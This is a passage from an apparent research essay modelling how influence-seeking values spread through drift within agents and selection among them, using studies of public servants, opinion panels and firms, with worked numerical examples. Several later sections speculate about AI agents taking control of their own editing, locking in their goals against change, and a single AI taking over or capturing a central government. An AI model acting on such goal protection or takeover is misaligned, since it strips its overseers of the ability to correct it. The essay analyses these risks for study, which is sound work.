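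The students' generosity and concern for pay explain part of the link between honesty and public service. Those who gave more money away in another game cheated less and were more likely to want public jobs, while those who cared most about pay cheated more and were less likely to want them. Controlling for both traits reduced the link by 30%. In India, by contrast, students who behaved more generously were less likely to want government jobs.

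A simple model in Hanna and Wang's draft shows why dishonest people might seek government jobs in one country and avoid them in another. A person compares the private wage with the government wage plus anything else the government job offers, such as bribes or the satisfaction of serving the public. Suppose the private wage is 70 and the government wage is 60. If a dishonest person could collect 20 in bribes, the government job is worth 80 to them, and they take it. If bribes would bring only 2, it is worth 62, and they take the private job. Someone who values public service at 15 would still take the government job, which is worth 75 to them.

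If the second country raised its government wage to 69, the job would be worth 71 to the dishonest person, who would now apply. Barfort and colleagues found this effect when they asked students to choose between jobs at various hypothetical wages. Higher public pay attracted more of the dishonest students. The sign of the selection term can therefore depend on how much an office pays, even if nobody's character changes.

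Olsen, Hjorth and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Dishonesty in the Public Sector*, tested more of these future officials. Among 441 prospective public employees in Denmark, dishonesty was strongly associated with low motivation to serve the public. Among 1,091 in ten countries, those from more corrupt countries tended to be more dishonest. This second result doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because people who grow up in a corrupt country may learn to cheat before they think about careers.

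Working in an honest bureaucracy might also make people more honest. *Public sector culture does not increase honest behavior* reports randomised trials in five countries that found no such effect. But the trials tested the effect of briefly reminding public employees of their professional identity just before a cheating game, so long service might still change people.

Other people's choices also affect who gets power. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a laboratory election in which players chose representatives to act for them in a game where everyone could gain by contributing. After the first game, the representatives who won re-election had contributed significantly less than those whom voters removed. This tendency was weaker after the second game. Players who had pledged to be selfish mostly voted for selfish candidates,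 and those who had pledged to be fair mostly voted for fair ones. A selfish representative can benefit voters by making other groups contribute more. Selection can thus favour selfish people even when they have sought power no harder than others, because someone else wants them to have it.

### How public opinion changes

Most of these studies concern honesty. Surveys of public opinion cover many more values, and sociologists use them to ask a similar question about whole societies. Opinion can change because people change their minds or because younger generations with different views replace older ones.

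Suppose 40 of 100 adults support some policy. Over a decade, 20 adults die, 4 of them supporters, and 20 young people reach adulthood, 14 of them supporters. Support rises from 40 to 50 even though nobody has changed their mind. If 4 of the remaining opponents also changed their minds, support would rise to 54, with 10 points from replacement and 4 from conversion.

Replacement, like selection among agents, requires no one to change, but the two processes differ. In this example, supporters' families did not grow faster than opponents' families. If each young adult takes the place of one relative who died, every family line stays the same size, and the Price equation assigns the 10 points to transmission because the lines now hold different views. If the analyst counts young adults as new entrants, the 10 points go into the extra term for newcomers. Replacement would involve selection if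 supporters had raised more children and those children had kept their parents' views.

Panel studies, which interview the same people repeatedly, can show whether individuals really change. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two accounts. The first is that people update their views and keep the new ones until something else changes them. The second is that adults have settled views, and their answers only fluctuate around them.

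Three interviews are enough to tell these accounts apart. Suppose someone answers 4 on a ten-point scale and two years later answers 6. The best guess for the third interview is about 6 if the person has updated, but about 5 if the person has a settled view and the answers merely vary, because both earlier answers are then equally informative.

Kiley and Vaisey applied this test to 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, using panels from 2006 to 2014. The results were mixed but more consistent with people having settled views. Lasting change was somewhat more common among younger people, and in public behaviour and views on prominent issues.

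Each person in these panels took part for only about four years, so the test could miss slow changes. Philipp Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six longer panel studies from five countries, with 428 measures, and found that lasting change was common in adulthood. The two studies disagree about how settled adults are, but both are compatible with early influence and later change. Neither shows how often people come to want power for its own sake. If that desire follows the same pattern as most other attitudes in Kiley and Vaisey's data, shielding adults from temptation would do less to prevent it than changing what young people learn.

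### Why inertia leaves change to selection

In *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977), Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that if firms can't change as fast as their surroundings, an industry changes mainly because some firms fail and others grow or enter. They objected to the habit of explaining an industry's mix of firms by how managers adapt. Firms find it hard to change because they have invested in particular buildings, machines and skills, their leaders receive limited information, and departments resist changes that would take resources from them. Laws and customers' expectations also limit how firms can change.

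A worked example shows what this claim involves. Suppose firms of an old type hold 90% of an industry and do not grow, while firms of a new type hold 10% and grow by 10% a year. Selection then adds 0.89 percentage points to the new type's share in the first year. How much conversion adds depends on how many of the old firms, measured by size, manage to adopt the new type after that growth:

| Old firms that convert in the year | Points from selection | Points from conversion | Part due to selection |
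|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.89 | 4.46 | 17% |
| 0.5% | 0.89 | 0.45 | 67% |
| 0% | 0.89 | 0 | 100% |

Inertia makes selection responsible for a larger share of the change, but selection runs no faster in that year, so the industry as a whole changes more slowly. Hannan and Freeman claim that inertia makes selection more important relative to change within firms, not that inert firms face stronger competition.

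In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), Hannan and Freeman argued that selection itself may produce inertia. Customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. To do this, an organisation has to repeat its routines faithfully from day to day, which makes them hard to change. A firm that reorganises becomes less reliable for a while and so risks failure, even if the new structure would have suited it better in the end. Hannan and Freeman expected inertia to be strongest in a firm's core, which includes its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and general marketing strategy.

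A firm's stated goals may differ from the ones it pursues. It could keep the same mission statement for fifty years while its managers come to care mainly about its size. Routines that resist change are therefore only indirect evidence that a firm's values have stayed the same.

This argument and Yudkowsky's claim that corporations have too little heredity to evolve could both be true. Hannan and Freeman were writing mostly about whether an existing firm resembles its earlier self, and Yudkowsky about whether new firms resemble the firms they come from. A firm could change little during its life and still found subsidiaries unlike itself.

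### What applies to artificial agents

The methods of these studies apply to AI systems better than the measurements do. Enemark and colleagues needed close elections because they could not copy a politician and put only one copy in office. Researchers could copy an AI agent, give one copy control over other agents' resources, and compare it with an identical copy that has no such control. They could then take the control away and see whether the difference disappeared, which would help to distinguish a lasting change of values from a response to temptation. They could also examine the agents' internal workings, whereas people have limited access to their own motives and dice games reveal those motives only indirectly.

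The contrast between India and Denmark should apply to AI systems in a general form, since it requires only that different roles reward different traits. But people, rather than the systems themselves, usually decide which systems get more responsibility, so the laboratory election is a closer parallel than the surveys of students. A company that benefits when its agent drives hard bargains with everyone else may give that agent more influence for the same reason that voters re-elected selfish representatives.

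The size of the effects in humans gives little guidance about AI systems. Testosterone has no obvious counterpart in software, and AI systems learn from different experiences than Swiss students do. Human societies also replace their members every few decades with people who form their own values, because parents and founders can't copy theirs reliably, as Christiano noted. A politician who came to love power while using it for other things can't pass that love on intact to a successor, but a digital agent that changed in the same way might pass it on to every copy.

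Inertia may also differ between firms and AI systems. Reorganising a firm is costly and risky, while software is easy to edit. AI systems should therefore be less inert than firms as long as someone outside them controls the editing. If AI agents gained control of their own editing and protected their goals from change, they would become inert by choice, and Hannan and Freeman's claim would apply to them too.

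## How the two routes combine, and what goes wrong when they are confused

If AI agents learn to keep their values fixed, drift within agents will slow or stop. That could strengthen selection among them, because a value that gains a share of influence through faster growth will then keep it. Drift and selection affect each other in several other ways, and forecasts that ignore this can be badly wrong.

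### How keeping goals can strengthen selection

In the running example, influence-valuers' holdings grow by 10% a period and everyone else's grow by 5%. Suppose that each period, after this growth, a fraction *m* of the influence-valuers' holdings passes to successors who don't value influence for its own sake, and that nobody changes in the other direction. The influence-valuers' holdings are then multiplied by 1.10 × (1 − *m*) each period. If their share of all influence is *p*, total influence is multiplied by 1.05 + 0.05*p*. Their share stays the same when these two factors are equal:

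1.10 × (1 − *m*) = 1.05 + 0.05*p*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 22*m*

A loss of 1% a period therefore gives the long-run share of 78% mentioned earlier, and a loss of 1/22 (about 4.5%) gives a share of zero.

The influence-valuers' share levels off at 78% because selection weakens when few other agents are left to gain on. When influence-valuers hold 10% of the total, selection adds 0.43 percentage points a period and reversion to other values removes only 0.10. At 78%, selection adds 0.79 points and reversion removes the same amount.

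Frank's 2011 article describes the matching balance for a harmful gene. The gene's frequency settles at μ/*s*, where μ is the rate at which mutation produces it and *s* is the fraction by which it lowers reproduction. Here, caring about something other than influence corresponds to the harmful gene. The rate μ is 0.01 and *s* is 1 − 1.05/1.10, or about 0.045, so agents with other values end up with 22%.

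If every agent becomes able to protect its goals completely, *m* falls to zero and the influence-valuers' long-run share rises to 100%, as long as they keep growing faster. This is true even if many other agents used to convert to valuing influence, though the rise may then take longer.

### How drift supplies what selection spreads

Selection can spread influence-seeking values only after something else has produced them, but a very small amount of drift is enough. Suppose that each period, agents with 0.01% of the other agents' holdings come to value influence. If everyone's holdings grow at the same rate, influence-valuers need about 6,900 periods to hold half of the total. If theirs grow by 10% per period and the others' by 5%, they need only about 132.

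Stopping drift after it has begun achieves much less than preventing it. If the conversions end for good after a single period, influence-valuers start with one ten-thousandth of the total and still reach half after about 200 periods. A group that small could easily die out by chance, so these averages overstate its prospects. Goal protection still helps most if it is in place before anyone values influence for its own sake, since afterwards it protects that value too. Even then, someone could build a new agent that values influence for its own sake.

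### What competition does to agents that guard their goals

An agent that cares about art has to check that a successor also cares about art before handing over its resources, but an agent that is content with any powerful successor can skip the check. Carlsmith lists this among the ways agents with good values might fall behind, since agents that worry less about value drift don't spend resources preventing it.

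Skipping the check also has a drawback, because some successors will turn out to want something else. Suppose a line of agents makes no checks, grows by 10% a period and loses 1% of its holdings to other values each period. The holdings that still serve the original value grow by 8.9% a period. Checks that prevented the whole loss would therefore help the value spread only if they slowed growth by less than 1.1 percentage points. If they slowed it by three points, the line without checks would end up with more holdings serving the original value than the line with checks, as well as more holdings in total.

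Competition therefore favours some protection of goals, but not necessarily as much as possible. The best amount is probably lower when unclaimed resources are plentiful, because an agent that stops to check its successors' goals loses more of those resources to rivals.

Cultures are an example of competition favouring protection. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that cultural evolution leads to a world dominated by cultures that are good at entrenching themselves. A culture that teaches its children thoroughly and discourages them from leaving spends effort and loses ideas, but it keeps the members it gains. Whether it spreads depends on which effect is larger.

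Carlsmith thinks an agent might also gain a competitive advantage by starting to value useful things, such as power, for their own sake. He describes this pressure as gradual, so an agent could benefit from even a partial change. If so, intrinsification and selection would push in the same direction. The change inside the agent would count in the transmission term when it happened, and the faster growth that followed would count in the selection term. The argument for this advantage is strongest for short-sighted agents, since a patient agent could gather just as much power as a means to something else.

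### When one agent dominates

If a single agent controls all influence, no other agent can outgrow it, so selection among agents stops, but the agent's values may still change. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that a world government would let people choose the future deliberately but would not ensure that they did. For example, its leaders would die, and their successors might disagree with them.

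The government might also fall. Assadi points out that even if it lasted a million years before splitting into rival states, it would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time Earth can support life. Hanson expects that even a power that dominated Earth for that long would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Carlsmith doubts this because he thinks life may be so rare that no aliens are within reach.

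Competition can also continue inside the government. Frank's article includes a model of groups whose members compete for shares of what their group produces. Each member puts a fraction *z* of its effort into this competition, and the average in its group is *z*<sub>g</sub>. The member's success is

*w* = (*z*/*z*<sub>g</sub>) × (1 − *z*<sub>g</sub>)

The first part is the member's share, which grows with its own competitiveness. The second is the group's output, which falls as its members compete more. Selection within groups therefore favours competitive members, while selection among groups favours groups whose members hold back. Frank finds that these pressures balance at

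*z*\* = 1 − *r*

where *r* is the fraction of all the variation in competitiveness that lies between groups. If three quarters of the variation lies between groups, members put 25% of their effort into competing with each other. If there is only one group, *r* is zero, and the model predicts that members will put all their effort into it.

A real government could avoid that extreme by promoting officials for honesty, which the model leaves out. But the result shows how removing a state's rivals could remove a restraint on its officials. Frank also describes Levin and Bull's argument that during a long infection, parasites compete inside the host for many generations, and strains can evolve that kill the host and themselves with it. A government designed to last for a million years would give its factions many rounds of competition.

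Ending competition could even help influence-seeking values spread. Suppose drift converts 1% of other agents' holdings to influence-seeking values each period, but developers find and delete 10% of the influence-valuers' holdings. Before drift is counted, the influence-valuers' holdings then shrink by 1% a period while the others' grow by 5%. The influence-valuers' share of the total settles at about 17.5%, where drift adds to it as fast as selection reduces it. If a new world government makes everyone's holdings grow at the same rate but does nothing about drift, influence-valuers will reach half of the total about 50 periods later.

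### What counts as one agent

Suppose a foundation has ten staff members with equal say, and all of them want to cure a disease. Each year one of them leaves, and the foundation hires someone who cares mainly about how big the foundation gets. After ten years the foundation pursues size instead of a cure, although no member's values have changed.

If we treat the foundation as the agent, this is within-agent drift, and the influence-valuing share rises by 10 percentage points a year through the transmission term. If we treat the staff as the agents, nobody has drifted. The first year's 10 points all come from a newcomer. In the second year, 9 points come from another newcomer and 1 comes from selection, because a member who wanted a cure has left and the remaining members' shares have grown.

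Both accounts are correct, but they call for different responses. A founder who wants the foundation to keep its purpose should treat it as one agent and pay attention to hiring. Someone who checked only whether individual staff had been corrupted would find nothing wrong. A government worried about which foundations were growing would have to compare them, because those that care about size might also attract more donations.

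People can easily switch from a claim about one agent to a claim about a population of agents without noticing. For example, someone might show that an AI model keeps its goals for as long as it is in use and conclude that a company's AI workforce will keep the same goals for decades. If the company replaces the model every few months, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the workforce's goals depend on how closely each new model resembles the last.

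### The four cases

Drift and selection can each be present or absent. The forecasts below assume that influence-valuers start with 10% of all influence and that, where there is selection, the growth rates are 10% and 5%.

| Case | Forecast | What could change the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Their share stays near 10%, apart from luck. | Changing who has influence at the start; sharing risks |
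| Drift only | Their share settles where conversions in the two directions cancel out. It reaches 91% if 1% of others convert and 0.1% of influence-valuers revert each period. | Protecting goals; choosing successors carefully |
| Selection only | Their share approaches 100% and passes half after 48 periods. | Changing growth rates through taxes or agreements; making holdings easy to defend |
| Both | Their share settles where drift and selection balance. It reaches 78% if 1% of influence-valuers revert and nobody converts. | Both kinds of measure, depending on the size and direction of each effect |

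The starting share affects the final outcome only when there is neither drift nor selection. In the other three examples, influence-valuers would end up with the same share whether they started with 10% or 50%. Someone who wants to affect the very long run must therefore change the rates of growth and conversion, or stop the process while that is still possible.

This qualifies Tomasik's point that, if values stay fixed, a value's expected future influence is roughly proportional to its present share. That is reasonable if influence shifts only by luck, or if nobody can tell which values grow faster, but it fails if one group is known to have a lasting advantage. In the selection-only case, agents with other values hold about 10% after 95 periods if they started with 90%, but only about 1% if they started with 50%. A larger starting share still helps, but both shares are heading towards zero.

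### Mistakes that come from confusing the routes

One mistake is to conclude that the world's values will be stable because each agent's values are. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) gives several reasons why values, which have changed throughout history, might stop changing. People might live forever, design successors who share their values, or edit their own preferences to make them permanent. In one example, Stalin uploads his mind to a computer and fills the government and army with copies of himself.

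The copies would keep Stalin's values, but a rival state that grew faster could still overwhelm them. Forethought recognises this and says the regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. The essay separately discusses what could prevent interference, such as one group controlling the whole world or defenders having a lasting advantage. Anyone who relies on immortality alone is predicting the first row of the table, but the argument supports only the third.

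The opposite mistake is to see that powerful agents value influence and conclude that power corrupted them. In the selection-only case, influence-valuers hold 90% of all influence after 95 periods, although nobody's values have changed. An observer who blamed corruption might refuse to give power to a person who loved craftsmanship, for fear that she would stop caring about it. She would have used that power differently, and refusing her would leave more influence for those who already wanted it.

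Assadi makes a similar point about the spread of farming, which Jared Diamond called "the worst mistake in the history of the human race." Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over it. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. Assadi replies that farming wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it. In the same way, the world could become full of influence-seekers without anyone choosing to become one.

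The spread of farming also shows how an analyst could count one cause twice. If farmers drive hunter-gatherers off their land, influence moves between groups. If hunter-gatherers take up farming to avoid defeat and come to share the farmers' values, the hunter-gatherers themselves have changed. Competition causes both, but only the loss of land belongs in the selection term. Hanson's post *Fear change* uses "selection" more broadly, to include less successful cultures copying the habits and values of more successful ones.

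Either usage is fine if the analyst keeps to it. Suppose influence-valuing cultures go from 10% to 30% of the total, with 12 points due to conquest and 8 due to frightened neighbours who adopt their values. An analyst could say that competition caused all 20 points, or that selection contributed 12 and conversion 8. But crediting competition with 20 points and then adding 8 for conversion would count the conversions twice and explain a 20-point change with 28 points. The same double counting happens if an analyst counts the growth of influence-seeking divisions within firms as selection and then counts the resulting change in the firms as drift.

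People may also use a remedy for one route when the other is the cause. Suppose reformers replace every influence-seeking official with someone who cares about something else. If influence-seekers had taken over only by winning more contests, and no new ones appear, this solves the problem permanently. But if 1% of the remaining officials become influence-seekers each period, half of all officials will be influence-seekers again after about 69 periods. In that case, the reformers would do better to change whatever is corrupting officials, perhaps by limiting how long anyone stays in office.

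Measures against competition can fail in the same way. According to Hanson, MacAskill wants a central power strong enough to pause change for a while and limit competition between values, but proposes no regulation for the case where an AI with fixed values takes over. A central power could prevent entrenched cultures from displacing others. But it would do nothing by itself to stop its own values from drifting, and it might make a takeover worse by giving an AI a single institution to capture.

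### Whether values and competition will come apart

Writers on the long-run future disagree about whether competition will keep shaping values. Some expect competition and values to "decouple", so that the values that last will no longer be those that help their holders compete. In one version, a single AI system gains control and keeps its original goals. In another, many AI systems build successors that share their values perfectly, and the original mix of values lasts forever.

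Decoupled values can still change. The table allows for drift even without selection, so the single AI would also have to protect its goals. With many AI systems, perfect inheritance removes drift, but the original mix of values lasts only if all the systems also gain influence at the same rate. People who expect this usually rely on Christiano's argument that far-sighted agents can postpone what they want and compete as hard as anyone else.

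Sceptics reply that this argument assumes that successors will be faithful. If agents have to spend resources on checking their successors, those that care less about the result will grow faster. Defenders of decoupling answer that an advanced civilisation could carry out these checks with a very small fraction of its resources, and that it would lose far more to a bad successor.

Selection against careful agents is very slow if checks reduce their growth only slightly, as with the art-lover who postpones most of its spending. If a careless agent grows by 10% a period and a careful one by 9.99%, the careless one takes about 25,000 periods to become ten times as large as the careful one. Checks may therefore come to reduce growth so little that selection is negligible for a long time. But the agents being checked would also become more capable, and nobody has shown that methods for understanding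 them would improve faster than their complexity grew.

Assadi lists three things that could prevent an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. If such a future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least the probability that all three are missing. For example, if each has a 50% chance of being missing given that the ones before it are missing, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5%.

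All three conditions limit the effects of competition, so this estimate leaves out futures in which values change for other reasons. Assadi separately discusses what might prevent such drift, including AI systems with stable goals and longer human lives. To predict that present values will last, someone would need to combine the probabilities of escaping competition and escaping drift.

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano considers a different arrangement, in which AI systems compete for resources on people's behalf while people separately work out what they want. This would need AI systems that stay loyal and keep up with their rivals, and it would need people's thinking to go well without pressure from competitors. A commenter questions the second assumption, arguing that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through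 conquest or through copying by societies that wanted to avoid being conquered. Without such pressure, standards might decline or drift at random.

If the commenter is right, removing selection could increase drift. But the historical evidence is thin because it covers one set of standards over a few centuries. Competition may also favor reasoning that helps a society build weapons but not reasoning about what is worth wanting.

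The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful about competition. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, he argues that kindness, friendship and anger at cheats evolved because groups that cooperate do better than individuals who fight each other. On this view, freedom from competition would not protect human values, because most random changes to them would make them worse.

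Millidge also explains why one type of agent might not take over completely. As a species becomes common, others gain more by specialising in countering it, so its advantage shrinks. In the running example, the influence-valuers' growth advantage might be five points when they are rare and disappear when they hold 40%, because the others join forces against them. Selection would then stop increasing their share at 40%.

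That outcome depends on agents having roughly equal power, being able to communicate, and dealing with each other often enough for reputations to matter. Millidge names several ways AI systems might not meet these conditions. Some could become much more powerful than the rest, and others could merge instead of trading. Very capable ones could work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, and so have no need for a general rule against it.

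Even if the conditions hold, selection for cooperative behaviour doesn't ensure cooperative values, because an agent that values only influence may also cooperate as long as it benefits from doing so. Cooperation among strong agents also doesn't protect weak ones. Carlsmith doubts that competition gives agents much reason to be kind to those who can offer them nothing, and people might have nothing to offer if AI systems did nearly all the work.

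The outcome may depend on whether competition ends before AI systems can reliably protect their goals. If AI systems learn to protect their goals while many rivals are still competing, selection will act on values that no longer change. If one power wins before anyone can protect goals reliably, its values may drift for a long time with nothing outside to check them. Either selection or drift could change the world's values greatly before both conditions for stability are met, and the values that then became permanent might be ones few people today would choose. Forethought thinks it fairly likely that events within our lifetimes will have lasting effects of this kind, but expects this century to remove only about a third of the variance in how good the future could be.
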